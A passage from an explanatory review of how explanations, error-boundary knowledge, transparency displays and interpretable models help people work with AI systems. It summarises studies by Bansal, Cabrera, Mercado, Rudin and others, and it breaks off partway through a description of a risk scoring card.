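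The researchers then recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Some saw no explanation, some saw saliency maps, some saw bars for the six types of reward, and some saw both. The maps came from a perturbation method that changed one property of one object, for example turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the agent's estimate changed. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent worked. The researchers graded these for ideas such as the agent maximising its score and preferring large, healthy targets.

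People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Part of the gain may have come from people repeating what was on the screen, since they got credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the bars showed the scores it expected. Of the 46 people who said the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars.

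The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. Even when it evaluated an attack on an enemy, it often predicted heavy losses from damage to its own side. These predictions were left over from training, when the agent sometimes chose actions at random and hit friendly objects. Once trained, it seemed never to attack a friendly object if it had another option, so the flaw was hard to detect from its behaviour. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars.

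Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Each group, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate at several of the 14 decisions, and there was no evidence that any group improved over time. At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with none were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health and chose the wrong target, while a participant with no explanations correctly guessed that it would attack the weakest enemy. The first participant's rule earned credit in the written descriptions, but the agent did not always follow it.

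Reward bars did seem to help participants predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, and none of its six reward types concerned tanks. The two groups with reward bars predicted best at all three decisions with an enemy tank, but 77% of all participants got the hardest one wrong.

The explanations also took effort to use. People with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people with only saliency maps, and some people who had both said they were confused. With four possible targets and six types of reward, they had 24 bars to consider, each with five saliency maps. A game with hundreds of options would need a way to choose which bars to show.

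### The objection that explanations may be unfaithful

Many explanations come from a separate procedure applied after the system produces its output. Such a procedure can give a convincing account that has little to do with how the system works. Users have trouble noticing this because they tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. A counterfactual explanation is easier to check because anyone with access to the system can run it on the altered input.

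Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests for saliency maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This erased what the network had learned, so any map that depended on that learning should have changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised them, with more than 95% accuracy on those images but no better than chance on new ones. A map that explained how a network relates images to their labels should have looked different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

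Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner, but the maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained network.

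Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers randomised the first few layers, the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the label had already broken down. Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the shape of the input visible whatever the network has learned. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same problem in maps of a handwritten 3, which clearly show the 3 whichever digit's score they are meant to explain. To address this, the paper introduces a new method that passes the tests.

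Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tests themselves. If a picture contains a single object, an untrained network may also respond mainly to that object, so accurate maps of the trained and untrained networks could look alike. They built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, they paired photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the item from the first group, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients.

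This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether. But it does not help someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs of single objects, where the map may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the system it explains, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to rank the methods that meet it.

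### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly ask whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes a measure from Yeh and colleagues called infidelity:

INFD = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the part of the input x that the test removes, and s is the system's score. The measure averages the squared difference between the drop in score that the explanation predicts and the actual drop, so lower is better.

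A small example shows why tests of this kind can disagree. Suppose that a network gives an image a score of 1 if it detects a dog's ears or its muzzle, and 0 if it detects neither. In an image with both, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 1. A method that removes one feature at a time, as the saliency maps in the strategy game did, gives each an attribution of 0. A method based on the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, gives each 0.5. The widely used method SHAP approximates this value. Their squared errors are:

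| Attributions (ears, muzzle) | Test removes one feature | Test removes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each explanation does better than the other on one of the two tests. No pair of numbers would be right on both, because each feature's effect depends on whether the other feature is present.

Testing on real images is also difficult because a researcher who removes part of an image has to put something in its place. A grey patch may make the image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes two attempts to deal with this. Hooker and colleagues retrained the network after removing the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest, and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later researchers filled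 the gaps with more realistic content. Results still depend on the size of the removed regions and what replaces them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement.

New methods therefore need more than a good score on one or two tests. *CID* (2025), for example, reports that its method for measuring feature importance is more faithful than SHAP and two other established methods. One of the two measures it uses to test this is comprehensiveness, which tracks how much the prediction changes as the researchers remove the features an explanation ranks as important. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues' finding that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another, and recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

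Yona and Greenfeld suggested comparing methods on the task people will use them for. In the dog example, a user who wants to know whether the network will still recognise a dog whose muzzle is hidden needs the attribution of 0, since hiding the muzzle alone makes no difference. If the user instead wants to know which parts of the image the network can use as evidence, they need the attribution of 0.5, because 0 would suggest that the network ignores the muzzle.

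## The case for teaching users when the system fails

The argument for teaching users when a system fails is that they mainly need to know its error boundary and can do without its mechanism. A developer can test for failures without knowing how the system works. To find out whether a network recognises dogs with hidden muzzles, for example, she can run it on a few hundred such photographs, count the mistakes and tell users the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on when a system errs. It points out that an explanation may describe how a system works without revealing when it will fail, and that studying the explanation can take as long as doing the task oneself.

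The approach can also help when a system has no good reasons for its actions. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. It played about as well as a person. The researchers tried to explain its moves by testing what it would have done if, for example, an enemy had not been there, but its reactions followed no consistent pattern. When they removed enemies, marked part of the board as already visited or moved the player elsewhere, its score collapsed. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. Knowing that the agent fails when the board looks unfamiliar would help a user more than an explanation of any one move.

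### A worked example

Suppose a system and a person each judge 100 medical scans. Eighty are easy for the system, and it gets 95% of them right. The other 20 are blurred, and it gets only 40% of those right. The person gets 75% of each kind right. The developer then releases an update that gets 90% of the easy scans and 80% of the blurred ones right.

| Who decides | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
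|---|---|---|
| System alone | 76 + 8 = 84 | 72 + 16 = 88 |
| Person takes over the 20 hard scans | 76 + 15 = 91 | 72 + 15 = 87 |
| Person takes over 20 easy scans | 57 + 8 + 15 = 80 | 54 + 16 + 15 = 85 |

Before the update, the person is less accurate than the system overall, but she can add seven correct answers by taking over the blurred scans. She doesn't need to know why blur causes the system to make errors. If she misjudges where the system fails and takes over 20 of the easy scans, the team does worse than the system would alone.

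The update makes the system more accurate, but a person who keeps her old habit now gets 87 instead of 91. The whole loss comes from the easy scans, which she does not check and where the new version makes eight errors instead of four. If blur is all she has to go by, her best response is to stop taking over, which gives 88, so the team still does worse than before the update.

### Which error boundaries people can learn

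Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is correct. The user's mental model is a second function, limited to the features she can see, that returns true for inputs where she trusts the system. Where the two functions disagree, she either accepts a wrong answer or overrides a correct one.

To study how people learn this boundary, the researchers built a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A "compute" button supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

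4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8.

The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. A player could do well only by learning when Marvin erred.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and only later worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. On average, workers got closer to the best possible play as the game went on.

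Some boundaries were harder to learn than others. Teams scored higher when one combination of features, such as red squares, described all the errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The most difficult boundary was the one where Marvin could be wrong about any object. It erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The best strategy was unchanged, because accepting advice on the second group still earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. But workers who followed it lost 16 cents on about one in seven of those objects, and could easily mistake bad luck for evidence that the rule was wrong. The share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted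 the rule, this share rose over time, even if Marvin was sometimes right about those objects.

These results probably make learning look easier than it is. Each version had 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, but this may also have removed slow learners. Marvin's errors also depended on features that players could see, whereas a neural network may fail because of a pattern its users cannot perceive. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer the more predictable of two equally accurate systems and sometimes give up a little accuracy for predictability.

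### When an update moves the boundary

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the same researchers (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the game to study updates. They raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For others, the update fixed some errors but added new ones. Teams did better after a compatible update, but those given an incompatible one did worse than with no update, because workers had to learn a new boundary.

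The researchers measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

In the scan example, the old version was right on 84 cases. The update gets at least four easy scans wrong that the old version got right, so C is at most 80/84, or about 0.95. The team can therefore do worse even when C is close to 1, if the new errors fall where the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a local form of compatibility, which counts only the inputs on which a particular user trusts the system. An update would be locally compatible for her if it kept the system at 95% on the easy scans, with the same errors as before, and raised it to 80% on the hard ones. If she kept her old habit, the team would still get 91 scans right, although the system alone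 would now get 92.

Ordinary training does nothing to preserve compatibility. The researchers trained systems to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every system performed better with the larger training set, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model for predicting hospital deaths, which made errors on 60% of the cases it had previously got right.

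Their remedy adds a penalty for new errors to the usual training loss L:

L_c = L + λD.

The penalty D equals L on examples the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts double. The developer can raise λ to protect users' habits, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. In the tests, a moderate gain in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, while a large one could reduce it noticeably.

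### Telling users about known failures

Users who have to discover an error boundary for themselves make mistakes along the way. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether developers could instead tell users where the system fails. A behaviour description states how a system performs on a recognisable group of cases, for example that it confuses two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

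The researchers recruited 225 people and gave each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had advice from a simulated AI, and some had both the advice and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one problem group and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared with the items in these two groups.

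On reviews and birds, people given advice and descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. This was not the case on satellite images, where people alone already scored about 90%. Adding descriptions to the advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, so the experiment does not establish that the descriptions improved on the advice.

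The results for particular groups of items show how descriptions might help. On red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's advice did worse than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description avoided this. A bird-watcher who learns that the AI confuses these two species knows what to look at and what the alternative answer is.

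In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the problem groups, although participants could have improved it by reversing the AI's answers. Each review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is 20% accurate on a group, reversing its answers gives 80% accuracy. Doing this for both problem groups would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. The AI alone scored 73%, and participants averaged below 73% in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

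In the bird task, people who used the AI with descriptions scored higher on average than either people alone or the AI alone. This complementary performance was partly due to the study's design. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but they drew a third of the items from the problem groups, which made its score much lower. Such cases would be rarer in ordinary use, so knowing about them would help less.

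### Learning the rules automatically

Developers can use software to look for groups of failures. In 2018, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, whose work Bansal and colleagues discuss, trained decision trees to predict another system's errors. A decision tree repeatedly splits cases on whichever feature best separates errors from correct answers. In the scan example, the system makes 16 errors in 100 cases, with 12 in the 20 blurred scans (60%) and 4 in the other 80 (5%). If someone had recorded which scans were blurred, a tree would find that split and produce a rule that a person can read and remember.

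Onboarding means teaching users about such patterns before they start work. Mozannar and colleagues developed an example-based version. According to Cabrera and colleagues, the algorithm finds regions of similar cases around the system's failures, and users study examples to check their mental models. This method can cover failures that no developer has described, but users have to work out what the examples have in common. A written rule saves them that step but may be too crude. Nushi and colleagues built their trees to help developers debug systems, and Bansal and colleagues noted in 2019 that such tools still needed testing as aids to users' decisions.

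### Steering around planted failures in StarCraft

A user who knows a system's error boundary can sometimes change the situation so that the system does not fail, instead of just overriding it. Druce and colleagues observed this in a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They built a small battle game in StarCraft II in which a player could command all the troops or hand some of them to an AI agent. They deliberately made the agent stop attacking and simply walk toward the enemy in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

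Players then studied replays with an interface that showed which features of the situation had led to each of the agent's actions. Afterwards they understood the agent better, made better decisions about when to use it, and scored higher. Many also positioned their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations.

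The players could do this without knowing anything about the numbers inside the agent's network. But they learned the boundary from explanations of individual actions, so the study also supports the case for explanations. The planted failures also followed exact rules that were easy to state. In this account, Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

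Correct information did not always replace a wrong mental model. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and expected the agent to behave like the AI in commercial games. After a few failures, some called it terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it failed in only about a third of the rounds. Others thought the agent was scared of big enemies. Some understood the explanation of a failure but still rejected it because they thought a human would never fail that way. To counter this, the researchers had players read explanations aloud, reflect on them, and compare clear examples of good and bad play.

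### What people miss when they learn from experience

Outside such controlled games, people often fail to notice even a strong pattern of errors. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which people watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. A simulated assistant gave advice that was right 75% of the time, so it made ten errors in each set of 40 videos. Nine of the ten were missed stalls for one group of volunteers and false alarms for another. A third group had an assistant that made equal numbers of both.

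Volunteers practised on 40 videos, learning the correct answer after each one, and then judged 40 more without feedback. When asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% said no or were unsure. Among the volunteers whose assistant erred more on one kind of video, 33 answered a question about its errors. Only nine of them named the correct kind, while 21 thought the errors were equally divided.

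This boundary was hard to learn for the same reason as Marvin's least predictable version. A lopsided assistant was wrong on 45% of one kind of video and 5% of the other, so neither kind was entirely safe. Volunteers also could not tell which kind they were watching, since that was what they had to judge, so a usable rule had to be based on the assistant's advice. With the assistant that gave false alarms, "flowing" was right 11 times out of 12, but "stalled" was right only 19 times out of 28. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect a team.

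Yet some volunteers benefited without being able to describe the pattern. Among those of middling ability, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the assistant that gave false alarms, above the assistant's own 75%. These volunteers were already good at recognising flowing blood, so they could reject many of the false alarms, and the assistant pointed out stalls they would have missed. There were only eight of them, but the result suggests that, instead of teaching users the error boundary, a developer can tune a system to make its errors on the kinds of cases its users judge well. Inkpen and colleagues found no significant improvement for similar volunteers with the other two assistants, which were just as accurate overall.

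People may also start with assumptions that make a system's weaknesses harder to see. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many another person or an AI system had. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic.

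Kelly and colleagues analyzed the scores people expected using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on the answerer's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. One version of their model assumed that workers credited the AI with a single general ability, and another assumed a separate ability for each topic. The second was better at predicting estimates the researchers had held back, assigning them about 10% more probability on average. People therefore noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others.

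But workers expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even after seeing scores that showed AI and human abilities varying in similar ways. After four sets on each topic, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average. Suppose an AI answers ten of 12 questions correctly on cities and four on art, but a user expects eight and six. If she would get nine on cities and five on art, she will answer the city questions herself and rely on the AI for art, which is the worse choice for both topics.

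### Somebody must first find the failures

Telling people where a system starts to fail could correct these mistakes, but someone has to find that boundary first. Cabrera and colleagues describe several ways to find it. Some programs search a test set for groups of cases with unusually high error rates. Others alter an input in a way that should have a known effect, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and check whether the output is what it should be. Developers have also asked large numbers of ordinary people to report failures.

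These methods all find failures only where people or programs search, and they can easily miss rare ones. If a type of failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. Ordinary use may not reveal such failures either. Years of play by experts did not reveal the ones that the attacks on KataGo exposed. A list of known failures could also do harm if users took it to mean that the system was safe everywhere else. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who saw descriptions of the problem groups tended to rely on the AI more for the other items. That was sensible in this case, because the AI was right on 95% of those items.

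Cabrera and colleagues argue that warning users about a known failure is useful even when developers could try to fix it, because the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to obtain, and fixing one problem often causes others elsewhere. Developers can give users descriptions of the system's behaviour until a repair is ready, then write new ones to explain what an update has changed.

Software could also apply the boundary. If a program can detect that a scan is blurred, it can send the scan straight to the person, and the team in the worked example gets its 91 correct answers without her learning anything about the system. Her knowledge of the boundary is most valuable when a failure depends on something the software cannot detect. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient is not taking his medication, which his electronic record does not show.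 If she also knows that the system's predictions are unreliable for such patients, she can override its advice when no automatic rule would have alerted her.

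## The case for showing the system's state and intentions as it works

Users can be warned only about failures that someone has already found, and a system update can make those warnings wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate equipment such as aircraft and power plants, therefore want the display to keep users informed while the system is working. The National Academies committee expected that as AI systems learned and changed, it would become harder to train people to hold an accurate mental model of them. It also expected the systems to encounter conditions that their own training had not covered. The committee considered gaps in operators' mental models inevitable and wanted designers to compensate for them.

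The committee distinguished display transparency, which shows what a system is doing in real time, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. It thought that operators in fast-moving situations would base their decisions mainly on the display, while explanations would improve their mental models for next time. Operators with enough time to read could use both.

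This argument also applies to systems that do not learn while in use, such as AlphaZero, because developers can release retrained versions. The committee points out that developers can update even traditional automation remotely, with little notice to the operator.

### Three levels of information

In 1995 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) matched each level to information that an agent's display should provide.

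| Level | The operator's awareness | Information on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceiving | The agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes |
| 2 | Comprehending | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account |
| 3 | Projecting | The predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty |

They applied these levels to a planned interface for one person supervising several unmanned vehicles. The operator requests a standard manoeuvre, software works out which vehicles to send and by what route, and she decides whether to use the plan. For example, she might want a boat inspected, and the software might propose drone B although drone A is closer.

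At level 1, the screen shows a map with both drones, their fuel and speed, and the proposed route. From this alone, choosing B looks like a mistake. At level 2, B has a larger icon because it suits the task better, and a fuel gauge divided into blocks shows that A could not complete the trip. At level 3, the screen adds an arrival time and a probability of success, draws a wide band around the route where the software's confidence is low, and marks the weather report in red because it is old. If the operator has just heard that a storm is approaching, she now has a good reason to reject the plan.

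In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues think displays can depart from this order, because an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since a good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable agent.

### Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles

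Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested displays built on these levels. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first gave level 1 information, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added uncertainty. The agent was wrong in three of each eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

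The National Academies cite the gains from each addition. Correct use means following the agent when it is right, and correct rejection means overriding it when it is wrong.

| Added to the display | Change in correct use | Change in correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Mercado and colleagues report that correct use increased only from the first display to the second, so the further 2% increase may be noise. If the figures are percentage points, showing the system's reasoning added about 0.9 correct decisions per eight missions (5 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.12), and showing its uncertainty added about 0.5.

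Participants became better at telling right plans from wrong ones, not just more willing to agree. They also rated the agent as more trustworthy, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. But no display combined levels 1 and 3 without the reasoning, so the experiment does not show what a busy operator would lose without it.

### A display that made people agree more

A later experiment with a similar task had a less encouraging result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A recommender gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

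In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the recommender gave each criterion. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the recommender rated better on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores. When the advice was wrong, this fuller display contained evidence of the error. For example, the map might show rain on a vehicle's route, while the recommender's travel time calculation lacked the rain symbol.

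With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice significantly more often (p < 0.001), decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. Telling participants the recommender's confidence made no overall difference.

The experiment measured these changes with two quantities from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

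H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means she better distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice, and a lower c means she is more inclined to agree. Suppose she accepts 40% of wrong advice with either display, but the fuller display raises her acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 88%. Then d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.43, and c falls from −0.29 to −0.46. In the experiment, d′ also rose and c also fell.

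If the advice is right 75% of the time, this change would give her six more correct decisions per 100 missions. It would not help an operator whose main job is to catch the system's mistakes.

Mercado's participants did better at rejecting bad plans, perhaps because they could compare the agent's reasoning with outside information, whereas the students had to find a fault in a calculation. The recommender also made harmless errors in a tenth of the missions where its advice was correct, so a fault alone did not justify rejecting the advice.

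People may also look less closely at a display when they expect the system to be right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2023 experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the automation was. More information helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more information rejected less of the wrong advice. Even with a display, users therefore still need a mental model that gives them some idea of when the system might fail, so that they know when to check it carefully.

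### Mixed results across studies

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about how well such displays work. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2022 and, according to the National Academies, found significant support for transparency as a remedy for "out-of-the-loop" problems. These arise when people who supervise a system, instead of doing the task themselves, lose track of what is happening and struggle to step in. But Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

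Displays may be useful even though the average result is inconclusive. The committee found that studies varied widely in what information they provided, so the average may combine helpful displays with unhelpful ones. Because of this variation, "transparency" is also too broad a term for designers to use in deciding what to put on a screen.

The findings on workload are mixed too. Kunze and colleagues reported in 2019 that showing uncertainty increased workload, although people trusted the system more and performed better when they took over from it. Several other studies the committee cites found no increase in perceived workload. Some research found that the effect depended on the operator's personality and that too much information could do harm.

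*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency up to a point, but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, this is not a failure, because learning about an agent's uncertainty should not necessarily make people trust it more.

Evidence that displays work by improving situation awareness, as the theory assumes, is also limited. Selkowitz and colleagues found better awareness when they added predictions to a display. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), people who supervised a robot in simulated streets adjusted their trust appropriately without excess workload, but more information did not improve their situation awareness. The 2024 experiment did not measure situation awareness.

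### Whether operators have time to look

Designers often introduce automation because operators have too much to do. Miller argued in 2021 that operators under such pressure cannot also study a display of the system's reasoning. He proposed that they learn what they need during training and planning, or in a review afterwards.

For example, an operator might use her software to plan a patrol in which a drone circles a harbour until its fuel falls to 30% and then returns. If she later sees it heading home, she will know the likely reason. A review afterwards comes too late to correct that patrol, but it can improve her mental model for the next one.

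Supporters of real-time displays reply that a system that learns can behave in ways the operator does not expect. The drone might turn back because of a fault, or because an update has changed how it responds to wind. The operator would then wrongly assume it was low on fuel, and she could discover the mistake only from current information.

Some evidence suggests that busy people can use such information if it is simple enough. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each source of information was. When the task was demanding, performance fell less with this aid than with automated advice alone. In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a second task to do by hand, and a fuller display still led to more accurate use of the automation without slowing decisions or increasing perceived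 workload. Participants in the 2024 experiment had no other task, so their faster decisions are weak evidence against Miller.

The National Academies committee left the dispute open and called for research on what information operators need and when. It partly agreed with Miller, because it thought people generally could not absorb long explanations when their workload was high. A colour marking an old weather report might help during a mission, while an explanation of how the software weighs weather against fuel could wait until the review.

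### Scripted agents and deep learning systems

Most of these experiments test whether people benefit from an accurate account of a system's reasoning when the designers already have one. They do not show whether a deep learning system could supply such an account. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes its agent as simulated. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers decided in advance when the recommender would be wrong and which error it would make. Mercado and colleagues also fixed how often their agent erred.

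Some real planning software can provide such an account. Chen and colleagues describe a robot under development to accompany soldiers, whose software represents goals, possible actions and events explicitly, so a display can use them directly.

*Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, describes a planned experiment in which two deep neural networks advise a player on how many aircraft to send to attack and how many to keep for defence. Some players will see each network's confidence in its advice, but none will see the reasons for the advice. The researchers warn that the confidence scores may become unreliable when a player ignores the networks' advice and creates a situation that was not covered in their training.

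A display for AlphaZero would have a similar limitation. At level 1, it could show the position, the move with the most visits and how the visits were shifting. In the worked example, the operator would see the search shift from A to C. At level 3, it could show the most visited continuation and the predicted result. But at level 2, it could show only that C had a high average value, not why C had that value.

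The prediction can also be badly wrong. During the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning would have reassured the user when she most needed a warning. A designer could fill the gap at level 2 with a saliency map, but an operator in a hurry would not have time to check whether the map was faithful.

The National Academies committee acknowledged that explaining deep learning systems at a deep, causal level may be impossible. It suggested that, if so, the problem may ultimately be to decide when using them is justified.

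## The case for systems simple enough to predict

If nobody can explain how a system reaches its outputs, one response is to use a different system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for bail, medical treatment and other decisions where errors can cause serious harm, organisations should choose systems people can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

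### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly has in mind explanations that are simpler systems imitating an opaque one. People could use a perfect imitation and discard the original, but an imperfect one is wrong about some cases, and users cannot tell which. If an explanation matches the system 90% of the time, a judge cannot tell whether the defendant in front of her is among the other 10%.

An imitation can also match a system's outputs while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

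This argument is weaker against explanations that report part of the system's own computation. The reward bars in the strategy game showed numbers that the agent actually summed, so they were accurate but incomplete.

Rudin also argues that readable systems often lose no accuracy. She limits this claim mostly to data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and false alarms:

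1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

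The constant λ sets how much accuracy a rule must add to be included. Suppose λ = 0.01 and three rules get 33% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule that lowered errors to 32.5% would raise the total to 0.365, so the program would leave it out.

Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each form requires 130 facts about a person and staff enter 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

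But COMPAS is not a deep learning system. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short rule can match a secret one. Her evidence about more complex systems includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

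### A score to work out by hand

Rudin reproduces a scoring card, also the product of a learning algorithm, that estimates a prisoner's risk of arrest within three years of release. The card adds one point if the person is 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one if they are 40 or older. Prior arrests can add up to three more points. The total corresponds to a risk:

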